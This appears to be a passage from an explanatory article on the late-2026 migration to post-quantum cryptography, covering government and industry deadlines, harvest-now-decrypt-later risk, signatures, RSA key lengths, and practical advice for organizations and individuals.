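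In November 2024, three months after publishing its first post-quantum standards, NIST released a draft timetable for retiring the older systems. The draft deprecates RSA-2048 after 2030, meaning that organizations may still use it but accept some risk, and disallows RSA of every length after 2035. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up the federal government's transition. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office, sets a 2030 deadline only for key agreement on the most important systems. That schedule is looser than Otto suggests in describing the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Britain has almost the same deadline for its most important systems, according to *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026).

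| Who | What has to change | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 | Otto |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own systems, the critical ones sooner | First half of 2027 | Ma |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 | Otto |
| US civilian agencies | Priority systems: key agreement, then signatures | End of 2030, then 2031 | Vought |
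| UK organizations with valuable data or critical systems | The most important work | 1 January 2031 | Hurst |
| US civilian agencies | Everything else | 2035 | Vought |
| Users of NIST's standards | RSA-2048 deprecated, then all RSA disallowed | After 2030, then after 2035 | NIST's 2024 draft |

OpenAI and Anthropic brought their date forward after their discoveries. The other dates were set before the rumor. On 3 December NIST (2026) urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems. It is also reviewing its older standards, so it could bring forward the dates in its draft.

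Deadlines like these often slip. Hurst recalls that the White House gave agencies until December 2009 to adopt DNSSEC, a way of signing the internet's address records. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST's scans still find federal domains without signatures.

The strictest new deadline applies to P-256 keys rather than RSA. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on a certificate authority's P-256 key. About a quarter of current web certificates depend on such a key. Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) found that roughly two thirds of those certificates come from Google's own certificate authority, which Hurst founded, so Google will have to do most of the work.

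The replacements must use either RSA or the larger curve P-384, all the way up to the root. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome will keep accepting authorities with 2048-bit RSA keys. Some websites may therefore switch to RSA after weeks of rumors that it was broken.

### Traffic that somebody has already recorded

An eavesdropper who can't read encrypted traffic today can store it and wait for a way to decrypt it, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later." The NSA wrote in a press release on 2 December that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

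Suppose a clinic sends a patient's record in December 2026 using RSA or elliptic-curve key agreement, and somebody records the connection. The record has to stay secret for 15 years, until December 2041. If an affordable attack on that system appears in 2028, whoever recorded the connection could read the record 13 years too early. Vought wrote in June that a quantum computer capable of such an attack might arrive "in the coming decade." If it arrives in 2036, the record could be read five years too early.

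Upgrading its software next year won't protect records the clinic has already sent, because, as Hurst points out, whoever recorded the traffic will still have a copy. If the clinic keeps its old system until the end of 2030, the last record it sends that way must stay secret until the end of 2045. In general, the period of risk is the number of years a secret must last plus the number of years before the replacement is ready. For the clinic that is 15 plus 4, so a break at any time in the next 19 years would expose records that should still be secret.

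The cost of reading the archive depends on how the clinic agreed on its session keys. If an old system encrypted them with RSA, factoring one key opens every session recorded under it, which could be years of traffic. With elliptic curves, the two sides normally create new keys for each session, so the eavesdropper has to break them one at a time. At $100,000 a key, the same money would open either the whole archive or a single session. The difference would shrink if an attack made later keys cheaper to break, as DeepMind's batch method does for 1024-bit RSA.

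Most people have few secrets they need to keep this long. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, but he doesn't much mind if somebody can see his Amazon purchases by then. Medical records, legal files and the names of confidential sources are more like the NSA's secrets than like his purchases.

### Why signatures are a different problem

Recording signatures does not help a forger in the same way. A browser checks a bank's signature to confirm who is at the other end of the connection at that moment. Somebody who learns to forge that signature in 2031 can't use it to impersonate the bank in 2026. This is one reason planners concerned only with quantum computers could leave signatures until after key agreement, as Vought's schedule does. Deeds and other documents that must remain valid for decades are an exception, because a later forger could backdate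 one.

Once forgery becomes practical, the damage is immediate, and the attacker does not need to have recorded anything beforehand. If the attack runs on ordinary computers, attackers also don't have to wait for a quantum computer. Hurst reports that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, refers to a significant advance of this kind against at least one widely used public-key system. However, TecStudio's *Firefox acelera criptografia mais forte após alerta da NSA* (2026) reports that Mozilla does not know the details of the discoveries. Valsorda still puts key agreement first, but thinks post-quantum signatures have gone "from a later thing to a now thing."

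Signatures also take longer to fix than key agreement. A connection becomes safer as soon as it switches to a better key agreement, whatever everyone else does. But a phone that trusts both a new root key and an old one will still accept a forgery made with the old one. The phone is protected only after someone removes the old root, and then every site that still depends on that root stops working. Certificate authorities therefore need replacements ready well before an attack becomes practical.

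### Whether a longer RSA key would help

A longer RSA key is the easiest change for many organizations, and the NSA already recommends at least 3072 bits for root keys. If RSA does have a weakness, how much a longer key would help depends on what that weakness is.

If the number field sieve became a million times faster at every key size, moving from 2048-bit to 3072-bit RSA keys would more than make up for it, since the longer key is about four million times harder to factor according to the formula for the sieve's running time.

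A method that changed the formula itself would be worse. If the constant fell from 1.923 to 1, a 3072-bit key would be only about 2,600 times harder to factor than a 2048-bit key. Scaling from the 829-bit record, factoring the 3072-bit key would take about 23 core-years, or about a month on 300 processor cores. A 4096-bit key would take around 14,000 core-years, which a large company could still manage.

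Longer keys would be nearly useless against a fast polynomial-time factoring algorithm. If factoring a b-bit key took b³ steps, going from 2048 to 3072 bits would make the attacker's work 3.4 times greater, but the time needed to sign with the key would grow at roughly the same rate. Making the attack a million times harder would require a 204,800-bit key, and each signature would take about a million times as long.

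A longer key doesn't fix a faulty key generator. If two devices choose the same prime, Euclid's algorithm finds it at 3072 bits as easily as at 2048. Against a quantum computer, a longer key only delays the attack until someone builds a somewhat bigger machine.

A 3072-bit key is still a sensible precaution for anyone who has to replace an RSA key now and can't yet use a post-quantum one. It adds little overhead, and nobody has shown that it is unsafe. But the other keys in the certificate chain matter too. According to OpenNET's *Let's Encrypt начнёт выдавать TLS-сертификаты на основе постквантовых алгоритмов* (2026), Let's Encrypt, the web's largest certificate authority, advises users to request 3072-bit keys but signs their certificates with 2048-bit intermediate RSA keys. Someone who could factor an intermediate key could issue a false certificate for a site whose own key was longer.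 Let's Encrypt can lengthen the intermediate keys if necessary.

### What organizations should do

The official advice starts with an inventory, because few large organizations know everywhere they use RSA. It may be in a website, a payroll system, a door lock or a program that nobody has updated for ten years. Vought recommends automated tools that scan code and networks continuously, since people can't keep up with systems this large by hand.

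The NSA also wants organizations to move to TLS 1.3, which US civilian agencies must support by 2 January 2030. TLS 1.3 rules out RSA for encrypting session keys and makes hybrid key agreement easier to add. In a hybrid, the browser first sends two public values, one for an elliptic curve and one for ML-KEM. The server answers both, which gives the two sides two shared secrets. They combine these to produce the session key, so an eavesdropper has to break both systems to read anything.

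A hybrid is useful protection when people have doubts about elliptic curves and, in the longer term, about structured lattices. Vought calls hybrids "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap." That may be true for an agency that has to rebuild its own software, but a website often only needs to update its server, since the main browsers already support the most common hybrid.

Organizations should also make it easier to change algorithms next time. NIST calls this crypto agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without losing security or interrupting operations. In practice, it means naming the algorithm in a settings file rather than building it into the program. But if a system still accepts an old algorithm, an attacker who interferes with the connection may be able to trick both sides into using it, so administrators also have to switch the old algorithms off.

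Some equipment can't switch to quantum-resistant encryption. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some devices on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Hurst suggests asking a vendor how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its own updates. If that requires replacing the circuit board, the customer can still buy something else. Vought told agencies to prioritize replacing equipment already in service that can't support the new encryption.

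Garrett describes a harder case, that of the many computers with a security chip that stores a private key to prove the machine's identity. Most chips more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, and RSA is much slower for signing, so many owners would rather keep P-256. Garrett estimates that getting a key out of such a chip costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip is safer than a stronger key on the disk, where malware could copy it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the cost of any attack, so owners can't tell which option is safer.

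### What everyone else should do

Most people only need to install updates. The makers of browsers, phones and apps choose the encryption, and they will replace it through their usual updates. Valsorda's advice to non-specialists was "as usual, make sure you can update things," which is a reason to replace a phone or router that no longer gets updates. Changing passwords would not help, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics that protects the connection.

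People who run a small website can generally leave the new certificate to their hosting company, but should check that it renews automatically. For people who log in to servers with SSH keys, Valsorda recommends updating OpenSSH and creating one of its new keys, which combine ML-DSA with an elliptic curve. SSH users should not follow the November advice to switch from RSA to elliptic curves, at least not to a 256-bit curve.

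Many people already use post-quantum encryption without knowing it. It protects 52% of Firefox connections, according to a Mozilla figure that TecStudio reported on 4 December. A few very large services account for much of the traffic, so this doesn't mean that half of all websites have upgraded.

Signatures on the public web are much further behind. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA-2048, and a browser has to check several signatures for each new connection. Browser makers and certificate authorities are therefore testing Merkle tree certificates, in which the authority signs a large batch of certificates once and gives each site a short proof that its certificate is in the batch. Google expects Merkle tree certificates to be available very early in 2027, and Let's Encrypt is aiming for about February. Until then, even a site with post-quantum encryption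 will normally prove its identity with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature.

### Cryptocurrency prices

Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* on 3 December that Bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low around the time of the NSA's warning. The timing does not show that the warning caused the fall. Bitcoin's signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve rather than RSA, so any traders who sold because of the warning were not necessarily worried about RSA.

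On the same day, four wallets that had been inactive since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer kinds of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. The oldest addresses often show the public key, whereas many newer ones show only its hash until the owner spends the coins, which gives an attacker less information. The transactions don't show why the owners moved their coins, though the warning would have been a good reason to do so.
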